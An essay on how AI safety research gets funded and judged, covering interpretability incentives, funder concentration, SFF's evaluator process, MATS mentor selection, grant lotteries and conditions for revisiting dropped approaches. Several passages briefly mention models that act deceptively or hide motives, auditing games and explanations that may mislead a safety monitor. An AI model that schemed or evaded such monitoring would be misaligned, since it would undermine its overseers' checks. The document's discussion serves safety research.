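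Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to judge projects both by how much they improve understanding of a model and by how well they perform on a chosen measure, but the essay predicts that in practice only performance will count. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, and researchers who do it must still beat simple methods that don't require it. The projects that survive will be those that beat the simple methods, whether or not anyone understood the model better. The essay calls this the worst of both worlds, because these researchers improve performance more slowly than people who care about nothing else, yet they can't pursue understanding for its own sake. It advises them to commit to one goal or the other.

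The essay's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a given explanation, and that an explanation may describe something that isn't there. The essay concludes that the method offers no real account of the mechanism and may also mislead a safety monitor.

This fairly describes the method's limits but is weak evidence for the trap. In Anthropic's auditing game, the method beat other interpretability tools when auditors could not see the training data, so it did improve a safety measure. Evidence about one method also can't show that a whole field has stopped rewarding understanding.

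Google DeepMind's team partly answers the prediction by allowing tasks that test understanding. For example, a researcher can use an explanation to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively, then test the prediction. Work on understanding can then produce results on the measures people watch. This doesn't help researchers whose explanations are still too incomplete to predict anything, which is common early in a long project.

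The trap is more serious when few people decide which work gets support. Applicants can avoid a single mentor who ignores the understanding scoreboard, but if the main funders, leads and mentors all ignore it, researchers have nowhere to take work that scores well only on understanding.

### More funders who judge for themselves

The most direct safeguard is having more large funders. Lewars argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that several smart people will correct each other's mistakes better in separate organizations than in the same office. Lewars tests for concentration by asking whether another funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the present one left.

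The 2026 figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* suggest that few funders could do this for a whole approach. If Coefficient Giving withdrew 5% of its total expected spending from one approach, the gap would be $50 million. SFF expects to give about $30 million in total. LTFF makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, and its current transition may delay them. Only Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic expect to give more than $50 million, and they have other priorities.

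Lewars lists several drawbacks to having more funders. New funders might poach experienced grantmakers and would probably make worse grants at first. Two funders might unknowingly pay for the same thing. Having more funders also makes it more likely that one will back a harmful project, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Lewars expects fewer than 15 large funders and thinks they could limit this risk by sharing information.

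Discussing proposals with each other would help funders avoid supporting harmful projects, but it would also make it easier for them to adopt each other's negative verdicts. They could keep more of the benefit by writing down their own decisions before they talk, and by sharing warnings about harm more freely than opinions about how promising a project is.

New organizations may also hire people with similar views. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's recruiting post noted that the recent graduates it listed as successful hires had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Those were only four people on one team, and going to the same university doesn't prove that people think alike. But a second funder that recruits from the same circle would add money without adding much independent judgement.

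Evaluators are already scarce. According to the same post, when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF asked why Coefficient Giving could not bring in temporary evaluators for a month or two, as SFF does. The grantmaker replied that some of SFF's choices looked doubtful given specific information, and wondered whether people with more time and context would have made them.

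Another reader suggested that Coefficient Giving share that information with SFF. This would prevent some mistakes, but it would also make SFF's decisions more like Coefficient Giving's. The two funders could learn more by recording where they disagree and checking a few years later which was right.

### Several evaluators behind one purse

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) shows that a single donor can support projects that most advisers would not choose. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor in its main 2025 round, but 12 evaluators took part, divided into three groups called tracks. According to *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), each evaluator stated how valuable each additional amount of money would be to each applicant. Tallinn likewise stated how much it was worth deferring to each evaluator. Software combined these answers, and Tallinn could then adjust the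 results.

The software also created an artificial evaluator from the average of all 12, which favors projects with broad support. The results for four grantees show how much the source of the money varied:

| Grantee | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Average of all evaluators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, a research and training organization | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
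| FAR.AI, a safety research organization | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $289,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, two projects | $43,000 | $161,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $244,000 |

Of the 88 recommendations SFF listed, 30 got all their money from a single track. Agent foundations, which Open Philanthropy had judged skeptically, was among the approaches that received support.

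An evaluator who gives a project nothing doesn't necessarily have a low opinion of it. In an earlier round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained that its software lets evaluators take turns allocating money, so they may give nothing to a project they like if others have already given it enough. A conflict of interest may also help explain why MIRI received $1,561,000 from the Freedom track but only $46,000 from the Main track. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was one of the six Main evaluators and presumably could not recommend money for it.

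The donor's opinion of the evaluators also matters. The Freedom track's three evaluators directed $14 million, or 41% of the total, though SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. The Fairness track's three evaluators directed $1.8 million. Separate evaluators therefore protect an unpopular approach only while the donor trusts an evaluator who favors it.

To reduce grantees' dependence on one donor, SFF made more than a quarter of its 2025 recommendations as matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors give too. The pledges could attract new donors, but grantees whose approach has a bad reputation may struggle to raise the money they need to claim them.

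Lightcone Commons extends the idea to several donors. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, writes in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that no donor can veto a grant that another wants to make. Donors can bring their own evaluators, follow existing ones or choose projects themselves. Habryka suggests that donors without a trusted evaluator spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates, or about 50 if they want to choose projects themselves.

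The platform charges 3% and pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct. Evaluators therefore earn more when more donors defer to them, which could reward telling donors what they already believe. The announced evaluators also include MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, as well as Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both worked on SFF's 2025 round. Agent foundations work therefore gets more sympathetic judges than at most funders, but those judges are less varied than the list of names suggests.

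### When one enthusiast is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) process can support a project that divides opinion. Its *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) reported that the results favored projects that excited at least one evaluator over projects that everyone agreed on. In the 2025 round, the artificial average shifted the results slightly back toward agreement, but it determined where only about 10% of the money went.

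The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) applies a similar rule earlier in the process. It says about 40 people have budgets, worth roughly $20 million in total, for quick grants before a round. An applicant who receives one of these grants is guaranteed consideration in the main round, so one person's approval is enough to put a project before several evaluators, who can then decide whether it deserves more funding.

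This design limits the damage from an enthusiast's mistake, but applicants have a strong reason to seek out the most sympathetic evaluator. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz writes that SFF has been unusually good at shutting out people who try to game its process, and that the new platform will need to do the same. Mowshowitz also worried that working as an evaluator could worsen the information that friends and colleagues share, though this had not happened at SFF.

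SFF's announcements show that unpopular projects can stay funded when evaluators disagree. But they list only how much money each group received, so they don't show whether those projects turned out better than the ones a committee would have picked.

### Room for disagreement in training programs

MATS has tried to widen the range of opinion among its mentors. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* described plans for an advisory board to help select them, and a staff member later said in an online discussion that MATS also uses a measure of research diversity. These efforts matter more now that MATS turns away most mentor applicants, because a shared opinion among its advisers can exclude far more people. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026.

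The program has also given fellows someone other than the mentor to talk to. MATS staff said in 2023 that they kept support separate from evaluation, partly to resolve problems that fellows would not take to their mentor. A fellow could use this support to think through a disagreement about an approach. Providing it takes staff time, and the fellow may still need the mentor's recommendation afterwards.

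Another recent change could make judgements more alike. Until 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants. The summer program then introduced a central review for everyone (MATS, 2026). This saves mentors time and treats applicants more consistently, but a blind spot in the central review now affects every stream. MATS could check for blind spots by showing a few streams a random sample of the applicants it screened out.

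### Paying for another look

In a partial lottery, funders reject the clearly bad proposals and choose at random among some of the rest. In Avin's simulation, combining a lottery with peer review did well when reviewers were unfamiliar with most of the possible research.

However, a lottery among all the proposals a funder rejects would reduce the number of good projects it funds. In the earlier example of a single funder with 100 proposals, replacing four of its 24 grants with random picks from the 76 rejected proposals would lose one good project on average and gain only about 0.2. A lottery among proposals that reviewers found hard to judge should lose much less, because reviewers' opinions are least informative for those proposals.

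Such a lottery would also help to measure the funder's mistakes. Chance alone would separate the winners from the losers, so the funder could later compare what both groups achieved. If the winners did as well as the projects reviewers had preferred, the reviewers' judgement was adding little near the cutoff. The comparison would need many grants and several years, and it could be less reliable if losing applicants found another funder.

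Reserving a share of the budget for dropped approaches would address the hot stove effect more directly, because it would keep producing evidence about them. At the stipend MATS pays in its extension phase, 20 researchers would cost about $1.8 million a year, plus computing and administration. That is less than 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026. But the work would occupy more than 3% of the field's full-time technical researchers, by the 2025 count, so the main drawback is the use of researchers rather than money.

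Their results would need careful reading. In the same example, only about 5% of the rejected proposals were good. If the same share of dropped approaches were good, and one of them passed at least three of five tests that are each right 70% of the time, the chance that it was good would rise to only about 22%. That would justify more tests but not a general return to the approach. A reserve would also attract people who are merely stubborn, so a funder would have to rotate approaches in and out of it.

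### Saying what would reopen the question

The easiest safeguard is for researchers who reach a negative verdict to write down then what evidence would change it. Google DeepMind's team named conditions for returning to SAEs but did not say how much progress would be enough.

In its December essay, the team says it is still excited about SAE research that could reveal evidence of scheming, with auditing games as a test. A funder could turn this into a more precise condition by agreeing to reconsider SAEs if auditors who use them, and who can't see the training data, find hidden motives clearly more often than auditors who use simple methods. A third group should train the models so that neither side can choose an easy case.

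A condition like this gives outsiders something to aim for and makes it harder for a funder to ignore good news. But someone has to check it regularly, and a badly chosen condition could preserve the original mistake. Dewey's test for agent foundations was whether it gave practical help with a real AI system. That test was clear, but it would miss a theory whose uses came decades later, the kind of science Ngo wants to protect. Funders could reduce this problem by asking supporters of the approach to help write the condition before anyone knows whether the approach will meet it.
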